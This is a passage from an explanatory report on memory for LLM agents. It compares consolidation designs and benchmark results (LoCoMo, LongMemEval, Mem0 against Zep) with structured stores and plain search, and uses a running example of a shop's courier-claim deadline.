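The evidence comes from an earlier test with 66 Minecraft tasks at seven levels of difficulty. At the two hardest levels, Llama 3.2-Vision completed 72% and 66% of its attempts with the graph, while no alternative method exceeded 12% at either level. Gemma 3 completed 72% and 32% with the graph. These differences are large, but the test strongly favours this approach because Minecraft has fixed, well-documented recipes in which one missing ingredient ruins the plan. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it in any other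 field. They also expect graphs to be easier to inspect than learned workflows and better for combining known steps in new ways, but they have not measured either advantage.

The graph's biggest weakness for the shop is that it doesn't yet learn from experience. Someone would have to add the courier's deadline after the teapot case, whereas ReasoningBank or ACE could record it automatically. The graphs also can't contain loops, which returns sometimes require, such as when a replacement dish arrives cracked and the agent has to start again.

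Leung and colleagues think the most dangerous failure is when the model wrongly decides that a requirement has been met. The record of its steps will still look orderly. In the shop's graph, "delivered within the last seven days" would be a requirement for filing a claim. If the agent counted from the day the customer wrote instead of the day the parcel arrived, it would mark the requirement as met and file the claim too late. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend checking important requirements against outside evidence. Here that means comparing the courier's delivery date with today's, as the function does.

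## How is consolidation designed?

Most of the systems described so far write to memory after each task, when they have only one case to go on. Consolidation works on several cases at once and turns them into fewer, more general records. Suppose the shop's agent has now filed five claims with the courier:

| Case | Item | Claim filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gravy boat | 2 days after delivery | Paid £18 |
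| 2 | Glass bowl | 3 days | Paid £25 |
| 3 | Set of mugs | 5 days | Paid £30 |
| 4 | Cake stand | 6 days | Paid £35 |
| 5 | Teapot | 9 days | Refused £40 |

The courier's refusal email mentioned its seven-day limit. A model could turn these cases into either of two rules:

- **Keeps the limit:** "Claim from the courier within seven days of delivery, with photos. It paid four claims filed after two to six days and refused one filed after nine. Sources: cases 1–5."
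- **Loses the limit:** "When a parcel arrives damaged, claim the money back from the courier, with photos. It usually pays."

The second rule is shorter and fits four of the five cases. But an agent that follows it might wait a few days for a customer to send better photos and miss the deadline on a claim the courier would have paid.

Which rule the shop gets depends on five design choices, numbered in this sketch of a full cycle:

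```python
def consolidate(log, notes):
    cases = log.new_cases()
    if len(cases) < 5:                                # 1. trigger
        return notes
    draft = notes.copy()
    for group in group_by_task(cases):                # 2. grouping
        evidence = [log.full_record(c) for c in group]   # 3. reading
        old = draft.entries_about(group)
        new = model.write_rules(old, evidence)
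        draft.replace(old, new)                       # 4. overwriting
    if passes_past_cases(draft, log) and owner_approves(draft):
        return draft                                  # 5. checking
    return notes
```

### When does it run?

*Generative Agents* starts consolidation, which it calls reflection, when the importance ratings of a character's recent records total more than 150. At an average rating of 5, that takes about 30 records, so an eventful day triggers reflection sooner. The model then lists questions that the recent records raise, retrieves records relevant to each question and writes conclusions that cite them. Park and colleagues added reflection because characters with only raw observations had trouble generalising, and people found the characters less believable without it. In the shop, five courier claims rated 3 each would add only 15 to the total, so the timing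 of reflection would depend mostly on what else happened that week.

LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams of agents, turns recent experience into procedures every *N* episodes. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, reason that a short interval gives the model too little evidence, while a long one leaves useful lessons buried in individual records. They tested four models on sequences of 100 coding, research or database tasks. LLMA-Mem's average score, which combines the quality of the agents' work and communication, beat the no-memory baseline by 0.3 to 5.9 points in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type.

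They compared different intervals for one model, Qwen3-32B, on the coding tasks:

| Interval | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 48.0 |
| Every 2 episodes | 45.1 |
| Every 5 episodes | 49.4 |
| Every 10 episodes | 46.9 |
| Every 20 episodes | 47.3 |

With three of the four intervals, the team did worse than it had with no memory at all. Differences this small could partly be chance, but they suggest that a shop can't pick an interval at random and expect to benefit. (Wu and colleagues also report that LLMA-Mem cut token use by up to 171.7% compared with rival systems. No cut can exceed 100%, so they presumably mean that the rivals used that much more.)

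A fixed interval also ignores what the episodes contain. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RecMem*, object to the cost of running a model on every exchange, as Mem0's original design and A-MEM do, because many exchanges contain little worth extracting. RecMem first saves each exchange word for word, along with its embedding. It calls a model to consolidate only when a new exchange resembles enough earlier ones:

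$$\big|\{\,j : \cos(v_i, v_j) \ge \theta_{\text{sim}}\}\big| \ge \theta_{\text{count}}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the embedding of the new exchange and *v*ⱼ is the embedding of an earlier one. The program counts the close matches among the nearest earlier exchanges. For task-oriented work, Dai and colleagues recommend a similarity threshold of 0.6 and a count of 4. If each of the shop's claims were a single exchange, and all were similar enough, the teapot claim would have four earlier matches and the model would consolidate all five. When a summary of the same subject already exists, the model merges the new exchange into it immediately.

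On the LoCoMo conversations, RecMem used 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory with GPT-4.1-mini, 87% fewer than Mem0's 1.52 million. It also answered more questions correctly, 81% compared with 63%. However, relying on recurrence can miss important information that comes up only once. Dai and colleagues give the example of a one-off safety instruction, and Joan's nickel allergy is another. RecMem would still keep her message in the raw store, where a search could find it, but might never turn it into a fact. RecMem relies heavily on the raw store. Removing it lowered accuracy to 52%, whereas removing the summaries of events lowered it only to 80%.

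Consolidation can also run when a piece of work ends. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, a system that keeps a list of nested purposes, such as "settle the café's claim" and, within it, "check order 12". When the agent achieves a purpose or fails at it, a model replaces the working details with the results and any lessons. In the March return, sending the replacement dish wouldn't have achieved the purpose "resolve the complaint", so the second crack would have stayed in the same episode.

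As Hippocam's history grows, it summarises older summaries again, so details that the agent doesn't use gradually disappear from the summaries. In tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hippocam came first or tied for first on seven of eight measures against six other systems, including Letta and ACE. On the eighth, a set of simulated science experiments, it scored 82% and ACE scored 92%. The tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much the timing contributed.

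Finally, consolidation can wait until the agent is idle. Researchers at Letta and Berkeley proposed using this time in 2025, under the name sleep-time compute. According to Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, the model works on lasting context before any question arrives, so that later questions can share the cost. In the shop, the process might go like this:

1. After closing time, the agent reads the open damage reports and the courier's terms.
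2. It works out the last day for claiming on each order.
3. It saves the dates where the next session will find them.
4. In the morning, it reads "Claim on order 12 by Friday" instead of rereading the terms and counting the days while a customer waits.

If nobody needs those dates, the shop has paid for nothing. This is also closer to preparation than consolidation, because the agent doesn't have to learn anything from past claims. Auto-Dreamer and Anthropic's dreaming instead use the time between sessions to rewrite the agent's memory.

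### Which episodes belong together?

LLMA-Mem groups episodes whose lessons have similar embeddings. It creates a procedure only if a group contains at least two successes, and it writes the procedure from the successes alone. Requiring two successes stops the agent from turning one lucky result into a standard method. For the courier claims, however, the procedure would probably omit the deadline, because the model would write it from the four paid claims without the refusal, and nothing in the paid claims suggests that a deadline exists.

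The refused claim would stay in LLMA-Mem's episodic memory, but the agent might not see it there either. LLMA-Mem searches its procedures first and turns to episodes only when no procedure is relevant enough. The faulty procedure would match every courier claim, so the agent would have no reason to look further. LLMA-Mem does keep count of how often each procedure succeeds and fails:

$$\rho = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

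With four later successes and one failure, the success rate ρ would be 0.8. That would make the procedure look reliable, but it doesn't show whether all the failures are late claims. A shop should therefore group cases by what the agent was trying to do and include the failures.

Consolidation can also combine the experience of several agents. Anthropic's dreaming, for example, can analyse sessions from many agents, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If one agent handles returns and another orders stock, both could use the discovery that the casserole dish cracks in its standard box.

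Sharing memory doesn't always help, though. In the coding test by Wu and colleagues, agents with separate memories averaged 49.4, compared with 48.6 when they shared everything and 46.9 when they shared procedures but not episodes. Wu and colleagues think that agents in different roles retrieved lessons that didn't suit their work. That is plausible, but the gap between separate and fully shared memory is small and comes from one model on one kind of task.

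### What may the process read?

A careful model could work out from the table of claims that the courier has some kind of deadline, but not exactly what it is. Six days was early enough and nine was too late, so the deadline could be six, seven or eight days. The exact number is in the refusal email. If the shop's log contained only "Courier refused claim", later consolidation couldn't recover that number.

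RecMem deals with this by reading the original exchanges twice. A model first summarises the group, then compares the summary with the originals and saves any lasting facts that the summary left out. For the courier claims, the second pass could save "The courier's limit is seven days" if the summary had omitted it. The comparison seems to help, since accuracy fell from 80% to 74% when Dai and colleagues had a model extract facts directly from the conversations.

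Auto-Dreamer has a consolidator, a separate model whose only job is to rewrite memory. It decides for itself which originals to open:

1. After each session, a writer model saves new facts and procedures, each with a link to the full trajectory it came from. It doesn't compare them with existing entries.
2. After a set number of sessions, usually eight or ten in the tests, the program selects part of the memory store. This "working region" contains the new entries and any older ones that the agent retrieved during the same period.
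3. The consolidator searches the store, reads entries and follows their links to the trajectories, up to a fixed number of steps.
4. It writes a new set of entries, each citing the ones it draws on.
5. The program removes the old entries in the region and puts the new set in their place.

It makes sense to select the entries the agent has just used, since these are the ones affecting its behaviour. If an agent had followed the faulty courier rule during the week of the teapot case, the consolidator would receive the rule and the refusal together. A new entry most often cited five earlier ones, so the consolidator was usually combining experience rather than copying it.

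The number of sessions between consolidation runs mattered here too. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, consolidating every ten sessions worked better than consolidating after every session or every twenty. The interval made less difference on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks.

### What may it overwrite?

Ye and colleagues write the replacement step as

$$B^* = (B \setminus R) \cup S$$

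*B* is the old store, *R* the selected region and *S* the new set of entries. In Auto-Dreamer, everything in *R* disappears from the agent's memory unless the consolidator writes it again. In most earlier systems, an entry stays until a model decides to change or delete it, so clutter builds up by default.

Consolidation can remove errors as well as clutter. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. The writer model's entries from earlier tasks named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived. The consolidator replaced them with advice to compare the available animals. With the old entries, the agent followed a faulty instruction to select an elephant in a form that didn't exist, and repeated the action 16 times. With the new ones, it finished the task in three steps.

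The same habit can remove details that the agent needs. In one household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, but the clock and the lamp were on different desks. An untrained version of the consolidator kept more detail about where things were. The trained version replaced this detail with general advice about examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. Consolidation could drop "seven days" from the courier rule in the same way.

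Auto-Dreamer keeps the full trajectories, and the consolidator can read them in a later run, but the agent can't retrieve them when it needs a missing detail while working. Hippocam avoids this problem by keeping the original messages underneath each summary, where the agent can open them one level at a time. The Minecraft agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* also keeps its records of what happened. Consolidation can change its notes, procedures and current plan but never these records, and the notes cite the episodes that support them.

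Anthropic's dreaming leaves even the old notes intact. Anthropic released it in May 2026 as a research preview for developers who run agents on its platform. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describe a process with these steps:

1. The developer chooses a memory store, a model and, if they wish, up to 100 past sessions.
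2. The model reads them in the background and looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on and preferences that a team shares.
3. It removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new, reorganised store.
4. The old store remains as it was. Developers can let dreaming update the agents' memory automatically or review the changes first.

Keeping the old store costs little because text takes up hardly any disk space. Reading the sessions costs more, since Anthropic charges for it by the token. The log also remains useful as evidence. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports a case from Anthropic's research in November 2026 in which dreaming corrected a false note by comparing it with the word-for-word log.

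Anthropic says that completion rates rose about sixfold when Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tested its agents with dreaming. This customer result comes from a product announcement that doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. The announcement also doesn't separate the effect of dreaming from the effect of having a memory store. Repeated rewriting can make memory better or worse, so a shop would need to compare its own results with and without dreaming.

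### How is the result checked?

The shop's owner could review each new rule, but she might well approve the one that leaves out the limit, because it is clear, sensible and true of most claims. She is more likely to notice the problem if the program shows her the cases behind the rule, starting with the refusal.

The program can also test the new notes on past cases. It gives a model the notes and the facts of each claim, hides the result and asks whether the courier will pay. Run on the five claims, the cycle goes like this:

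| Step | Following the sketch | Where the limit could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starts after the teapot case | Starting after case 4, before any refusal |
| Grouping | Puts all five claims together | Using only the successes |
| Reading | Opens the refusal email | Reading only "Courier refused claim" |
| Overwriting | Edits a copy of the notes | Replacing an older rule that had the limit |
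| Checking | Gets all five results right | Accepting a score of four out of five |

The rule without the limit would predict payment every time and still score 80%, so an average can hide the kind of error that consolidation is likely to introduce. A better check would send the draft back if the new notes got any past refusal wrong, along with the case that failed. Even five out of five would show only that the rule fits the cases it came from. A different courier may have a different limit, so the shop also needs to test the rule on claims the model hasn't seen.

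### Training a model to manage memory

Developers can also build the check into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Memory-R1, an early example, trains a model to choose between adding, updating or deleting a fact and leaving the store unchanged. It rewards choices that help a second model answer questions correctly.

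That reward measures whether the store contains the answers to the training questions, which is only weak evidence of whether memory helps an agent act. Ye and colleagues make this criticism of Memory-R1 and its successor Mem-α, and consider UMEM, another successor, closer to measuring useful action. All three update memory while the agent is working, so they have less evidence to use than an offline consolidator does. Ye and colleagues' own system competes with all three, however, so their account is not independent.

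To train Auto-Dreamer, they had the consolidator write several different sets of entries from the same region. An agent then attempted test tasks with each set, and the consolidator received this reward:

$$r = U(S) + \alpha\,\big(U(S) - \mathbb{E}[U(\tilde S)]\big)$$

*U(S)* is the agent's average score with the new entries. The second term measures how far the score falls, on average, when the program hides a random share of them (*S* with a tilde), and α sets that term's weight. Suppose the agent completes 60% of tasks with all the entries and 45% with some hidden. The difference is 0.15, so the entries evidently help. If the set contained two copies of every lesson, the difference would be near zero. If it contained harmful entries, hiding them could raise the score and make the difference negative. Without the second term, the store grew rapidly during training.

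Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, then tested it there and on two other sets of tasks. In each test, the agent started with an empty memory:

| Tasks completed | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Best rival | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
| Auto-Dreamer, trained | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

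Auto-Dreamer has a large lead over the best rival only on ScienceWorld, where its consolidator was trained. On ALFWorld it leads by less than two points, although the rival there, UMEM, had the advantage of training on that benchmark. Its lead is negligible on WebArena, where only the shopping and programming sites were tested. Auto-Dreamer's clearer advantage is its smaller store, which held about 7,000 tokens on ScienceWorld, compared with 81,000 for UMEM. Most of that reduction comes from replacing whole regions, since the untrained version's store was just as small.

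A reward like this penalizes the consolidator only for dropping information that the test tasks require. If one in twenty test claims were late, dropping the courier's deadline would lower the consolidator's score by at most five percentage points, and if none were late, the score would not change. A shop that trained its own consolidator would have to include rare but expensive cases on purpose, though few shops have enough cases to train one.

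### Consolidation into the model's weights

All of these methods write text. Consolidation could instead change the model itself, so that it can recall the courier's deadline without reading a note. The obvious way to do this is to train the model on new cases as they arrive, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that modern language models are still prone to catastrophic forgetting when they learn something new.

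Researchers at Google and Cornell have proposed giving the model a "sleep" phase to avoid this. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google published a blog post about the method on 27 October 2026, but a version of the paper had been public since September 2025. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, start from a model whose parts change at different speeds. Fast parts pick up recent information and soon overwrite it, while slow parts hold what should last. Before a fast part changes, the model stops taking input and consolidates:

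1. The program unlocks a small set of unused weights in the next slower part.
2. The model as it was before the change becomes the teacher, and the enlarged model becomes the student.
3. The student writes text, and training adjusts the new weights so that its predictions match the teacher's. All its other weights stay fixed, which protects what they already store.
4. Further training rewards the student for continuing the teacher's own texts in the same way.
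5. The program updates the fast part and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to it.

In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model generates practice texts that mix randomly chosen, unrelated parts of its knowledge. The program picks the texts that seem most useful, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It then rewards the model for texts that improved a copy's performance. This stage has little in common with Anthropic's product except the name.

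In tests where models learned new categories of text one after another, consolidation without the dreaming stage gave the best accuracy on all three datasets. Search Engine Journal also reports that models trained with the full method lost almost nothing of earlier languages as they learned to translate new ones. These results on forgetting are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers, and the category tests used fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. None of the tests resembles learning a returns procedure from a handful of cases.

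Another paper titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes consolidation over a shorter period. Before the model clears its recent context, it enters a sleep phase in which it processes that context several times and stores information from it in weights that can change quickly. The extra computation happens during this phase, so the model takes no longer to respond afterwards.

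For the shop, text and weights would differ in several ways:

| | Text | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of consolidating | A model reads the cases and writes notes | Each update needs training, and access to the weights |
| Cost of using the result | Notes take up space in the context window | The agent has nothing extra to read |
| Capacity | The store can keep growing, but the agent can read only a little at a time | The number of weights set aside |
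| Inspection | Staff can read a rule and trace its sources | Staff can only test how the model behaves |

Weights would suit broad skills that an agent uses constantly and that would take many pages to write down. The courier's deadline is a poor fit because the rule takes up only one line of text, so moving it into the weights would save almost no space. It would also make the rule harder to change. If the courier extended its limit to ten days, staff could correct a note in seconds. To update the weights, they would have to retrain the model and then test it on claims filed after six, eight and eleven days to check whether it had learned the new limit.

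The agent's behaviour could also change in ways nobody intended. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who leads the company's work on open AI systems, points out that people trust current models partly because their weights stay the same. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Two shops that started with the same agent would soon have different ones, and each would have to test its own after every sleep.

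## Do structured memory stores beat a long context or plain search?

Instead of building a structured memory, the kitchenware shop could paste a customer's whole history into the agent's context window whenever she wrote, or it could keep the raw emails and search them. Extracting facts, linking notes and consolidating cases are worth the effort only if the agent does better with them than with these plain methods. But when He, Zhoubian and colleagues surveyed earlier work for *Memory Tax* (2026), they found that researchers mostly compared new designs with other memory systems and often left out plain search.

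### The main tests

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which an agent receives a long conversation and then answers questions about it. The best known is LoCoMo, which Yuan and colleagues used to compare ways of storing conversations. Its conversations are invented. Some questions need one passage, some need several, some depend on dates, and some depend on general knowledge. A fifth group, called adversarial, can't be answered from the conversation. One question, reprinted in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025), is "Would Caroline likely have Dr. Seuss books on her bookshelf?" The official answer is "Yes, since she collects classic children's books."

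LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for any current model to read whole. *LongMemEval* (2024) has longer ones and tests five abilities: extracting information, combining sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. LongMemEval's smaller version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens per question and its larger one has up to 1.5 million, according to *LightMem* (2025). BEAM, introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), goes up to ten million tokens.

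*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) explains that MemoryAgentBench covers accurate retrieval, learning during the test, understanding a long text as a whole and resolving conflicts between facts. It also describes MemoryArena, one of a smaller group of tests where the agent has to act on what it remembers, so poor memory leads to unfinished tasks.

### Who grades the answers?

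The older method counts matching words. If *P* is the share of the agent's words that appear in the official answer, and *R* is the share of the official answer's words that the agent used, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that answers the Dr. Seuss question with a plain "Yes" gets *P* = 1 and *R* = 1/7, so it scores 0.25. The wrong answer "No, since she collects classic children's books" scores 0.86.

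In newer results, a language model usually scores each answer by comparing it with the official one. This avoids the Dr. Seuss problem but has its own faults. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 official answers, so a perfect system should score about 93.6%. One of these answers names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the agent can learn from the conversation only that it was a red sports car. The audit also gave deliberately wrong answers to GPT-4o mini, the usual judge. The model rejected about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted 63% of vague, on-topic answers, so an agent can often pass if it finds the right conversation but misses the detail. *MemDerive* (2026), a newer test, uses a stricter judge prompt and warns that its scores may therefore differ from published ones.

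### Memory systems against the plain methods

He and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested eleven memory systems, including A-MEM and the successor to HippoRAG, with three models on three tests. PersonaMem-v2 is about users' preferences, many of them implied, and MINT-Eval has questions that combine several facts from histories full of similar ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the percentages of correct answers were:

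| What the model received | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| The whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Results of one search of the raw text | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Results of two rounds of search | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| The best memory system on that test | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |
| Only the passages with the evidence | 92.8 | 69.7 | – |

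A memory system beat two rounds of plain search in nine of the 99 combinations of system, model and test, never by more than four points. It beat a single search in 22. These results are bad for the memory systems, but the margins are less certain than they look. With Luna, LongMemEval-S had only 100 questions, so a six-point lead is six questions. He and colleagues also let each method show the model the same share of its store, which gives the model less text when the store is condensed.

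They traced the losses to facts that were damaged or dropped when written to memory, and to facts that were stored but hard to find. Memory-R2, a system with a trained memory policy, kept only 73% of a sample of facts intact. MemoryOS, which sorts memories into short-term and long-term layers, kept 98% but still did worse than plain search on LongMemEval-S because stored facts could be hard to find. Memory systems had split them across records, mixed them with other material or reworded them so that they no longer resembled the question.

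The systems did answer some questions that plain search missed, so He and colleagues tried searching the raw history and the memory store together. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval-S from 73.6% to 82.8%, just above the 81.4% for two rounds of plain search. MemoryOS's score on PersonaMem-v2 rose from 48.2% to 53.0%, compared with 48.7% for plain search, but it still trailed plain search on LongMemEval-S. These results suggest that a structured store can help as long as the agent can still search the original text.

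Giving the model the whole history is also hard to beat when it fits in the context window. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 69% on LoCoMo with the full conversation and 48% with HippoRAG. The result reversed only on PersonaMem, where HippoRAG raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 65% to 74%. Newer models make better use of long histories. On LongMemEval-S, penfieldlabs cites 60% for GPT-4o with the full history, while Luna scored 84%.

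However, no one can fit ten million tokens in a prompt, so at that length the alternative to a memory system is search. Mem0 reports 64.1% on BEAM with a million tokens and 48.6% with ten million, but gives no plain-search score for comparison. *Beyond a Million Tokens* tests LIGHT, a design that combines episodic memory, working memory and a scratchpad. LIGHT improved average results by 3.5% to 12.7%, depending on the model.

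Structured memory stores and plain search both usually fail when a memory matters but nothing in the request resembles it. For example, a request to recommend a pan doesn't mention Joan's nickel allergy. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), agents recalled facts in up to 100% of cases when asked directly, but applied the same kind of fact unprompted in at most 16%. Plain search reached that 16%, and the best of six memory systems reached 14.4%, a difference of only two tasks out of 125.

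### Cost and delay

On LoCoMo, Terranova and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini used about 23,100 tokens per question when given the full conversation, compared with 3,500 with A-MEM and 650 with plain search. On LongMemEval, Mem0 reports about 6,800 tokens per question for its own system and 1,600 for Zep's, compared with 115,000 for the full history. It also reports that both systems respond about 90% faster than a model that reads the full history.

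Those are large savings, but plain search provides most of them without the work of building a store. A-MEM calls a model twice for every message it saves. In tests by Dai and colleagues, building the store for Mem0's original design took enough tokens to reread each LoCoMo conversation about 65 times. A store for a customer who writes twice a year will never save as many tokens as it took to build. The shop's record of its courier's rules, which the agent needs for every claim, might save that many within a week.

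### Mem0, Zep and LoCoMo

Companies that sell memory systems publish much higher scores than most of those above, and a long dispute between two of them shows why readers should be careful. In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues reported that Mem0 had the best results of any memory system on LoCoMo and that its rival Zep scored 65.99%. Zep objected in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had given both speakers the role of the user, which could make them look like one person with a changing identity. Zep also said that Mem0 had put the dates in the message text instead of the field Zep uses to reason about time, and had made Zep look slow by running the searches one after another.

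Zep first reported a score of 84% for its own system. According to Atlan, a data-software company, a recalculation put it at 58.44%. Zep then admitted an error and revised the score to 75.14%. It also pointed out that in Mem0's paper, a model given the full conversation scored about 73%, while Mem0's best result was about 68%, a comparison that doesn't depend on how anyone configured Zep.

| Who published the scores | Zep | Mem0 | Full conversation |
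|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues, of Mem0 | 66.0 | about 68 | about 73 |
| Zep, in its corrected reply | 75.1 | – | – |
| Memori Labs, a competitor | 79.1 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Mem0, in 2026 | 80.3, from Zep | 91.6 | – |
| Zep, later | 94.7 | 91.6 | – |

Both products improved over this period, but that can't explain all the differences in the table. The score for the full conversation, which involves no memory product, differs by about 14 points between two rows. Zep's published scores range from 62% to 83% depending only on how much text is retrieved. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), retrieving 40 records instead of 5 raised Mem0's score on LongMemEval from 27% to 45%, and that of plain embedding search from 35% to 52%. Mem0 reports 93.4% on the same benchmark with its own set-up.

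The latest claims have further problems. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* says that Zep and Mem0 were run with the same prompts and judge. But its accuracy and token figures for Mem0 exactly match those Mem0 had published, which suggests that Zep copied them. Zep's own score of 94.7% is higher than a perfect system should get, given the errors in the answer key. Hebb Mind, another competitor, says on its *LoCoMo* page that Mem0's score of 91.6% can't be reproduced with the code Mem0 released. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026) now gives 92.5%.

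Some published figures measure different things. *ZenBrain* (2026) lists MemPalace's 96.6% beside Mem0's LongMemEval score, but the 96.6% is how often a search found the right material in its top five results, whether or not a model then answered correctly. A buyer can learn little from any of these tables unless one party ran every system, along with long context and plain search, using the same model and judge.

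### Does each kind of memory help?

Terranova and colleagues used one set-up throughout and tested semantic, episodic and procedural memory separately. For semantic memory, they tested plain search over the conversation and A-MEM, a more elaborate version. For episodic memory, the model answered 199 practice questions, saw the correct answers and wrote a reflection on each attempt. The program then added the three most relevant attempts to each new question. For procedural memory, the model rewrote its own instructions after reviewing its practice answers.

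These are the average word-overlap scores, out of 100, with each of LoCoMo's five question types counted equally:

| What the model used | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 27.5 | 20.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain search | 7.9 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| A-MEM | 15.1 | 25.9 | 32.1 |
| Plain search + procedural | 13.2 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Plain search + episodic | 23.6 | 27.1 | 42.9 |
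| Plain search + both | 25.0 | 27.2 | 42.5 |

No addition helped every model. The episodic addition helped Llama most, largely by teaching it to say when the conversation didn't contain the answer, but Llama still did best with the full text. Qwen did best with plain search alone. The procedural addition raised GPT-4o mini's score on recognising unanswerable questions from 84 to 93, but its score on questions that need a single passage fell from 30 to 16 because the new instructions were too closely tied to the practice examples. But on QMSum, a test of summarising real meetings, rewriting the instructions helped all three models, because the original ones asked for short answers and the task needed longer ones.

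The study is less directly relevant to the four-way division of memory than its labels suggest. Dated conversation excerpts are closer to episodic records than to facts detached from events, and the "episodic" memory included correct answers, which the shop rarely has. The study also used small models.

Other evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the change. RecMem lost far more accuracy without its raw store than without its summaries. In SimSkill, the skills and the pages of facts both helped. Du writes that Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library, but a table in the same survey lists 15.3 as Voyager's lead over earlier Minecraft agents, so the figure can't be trusted as an ablation result.

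Even a sound ablation may not show whether a type of memory needs its own store. If the shop deleted its returns procedure, the agent would do worse because it had lost the information, regardless of how that information had been stored. A fairer test would compare separate stores with one searchable collection containing the same procedures, facts and past cases, and give the agent the same number of tokens in both conditions. None of these studies ran that comparison.

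### When the agent has to keep track of work

Agents have to act on what they remember as well as answer questions about it. The café's owner, for example, expects her supplier's agent to act on what she said about refunds. Zhang and colleagues, who found that agents often ignore an accurate checklist, also tested whether a memory system could serve as the only record of a project.

Their agent received a plan of 10 or 15 purchasing steps, such as choosing a vendor and arranging insurance. Over 44 messages, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, changed what another depended on, and sometimes mentioned a finished step without wanting it repeated. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every requested step that was due, did so exactly once unless told to repeat it, and did nothing else.

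Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of 10-step episodes and 50% of 15-step episodes when it had the full transcript. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the transcript with the plan, the last two exchanges and whatever a memory retrieved. With a top-*k* memory, which returned the five most similar past exchanges, the model succeeded in 0 of 128 10-step episodes and 2 of 128 15-step episodes. With Mem0, it succeeded in none of the episodes of either length.

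Retrieval mostly worked. But to decide whether it may place an order, the agent needs the current state of every step that must come first, and a handful of similar messages won't reliably include them all. Most often, the agent failed to do something that was due. These results are evidence against using any similarity search to track what needs to be done, whether it searches raw or structured records.

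In a second version, which separates the two better, Zhang and colleagues kept the transcript and added the retrieved records to it. The top-*k* memory raised success to 67% and 71%, while Mem0 left it at 43% and 45%, no clear change from the transcript alone. The top-*k* memory returned the agent's own receipts word for word, and the agent never repeated a step when the original receipt was among them. Mem0 returned sentences saying that a step was complete, but the agent often repeated the step anyway, even when the sentence named the receipt. Without a memory system, an agent that kept a running list of what it had done and cancelled reached 70% and 79%.

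### Is the structure worth its complexity?

The case for structured stores is strongest where the raw record is too long to read or doesn't state what the agent needs. For example, an agent may have to infer a good returns procedure from old trajectories because none of them states it. He and colleagues found that workflows and strategies distilled from past web tasks could beat retrieving whole trajectories, though on tasks involving other software tools, several memory methods did worse than plain retrieval. Du also reports that agents in MemoryArena completed over 80% of linked tasks with an active memory and about 45% with only a long context. That benefit would be large if it holds up, but the figures are second-hand and don't compare memory with search.

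The opposing view is that a capable model with files and a search tool needs little else. The evidence mostly supports this for questions about past conversations, but not every simple search is good enough. Keyword search alone scored 17% on LongMemEval in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, no matter how many records it returned. Arranging memories as files doesn't guarantee good results either. OpenViking, which keeps them in a folder-like tree, came last among the eleven systems in eight of the nine comparisons by He and colleagues.

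For the shop, the baseline is the raw log with a good search. Joan's address history and the courier's deadline may justify separate records, because the agent needs them often and the consequences of getting them wrong are known. A graph of every noun in her emails would be worth adding only if it beat that baseline on the shop's own cases.

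## Does repeated consolidation make memory better or worse?

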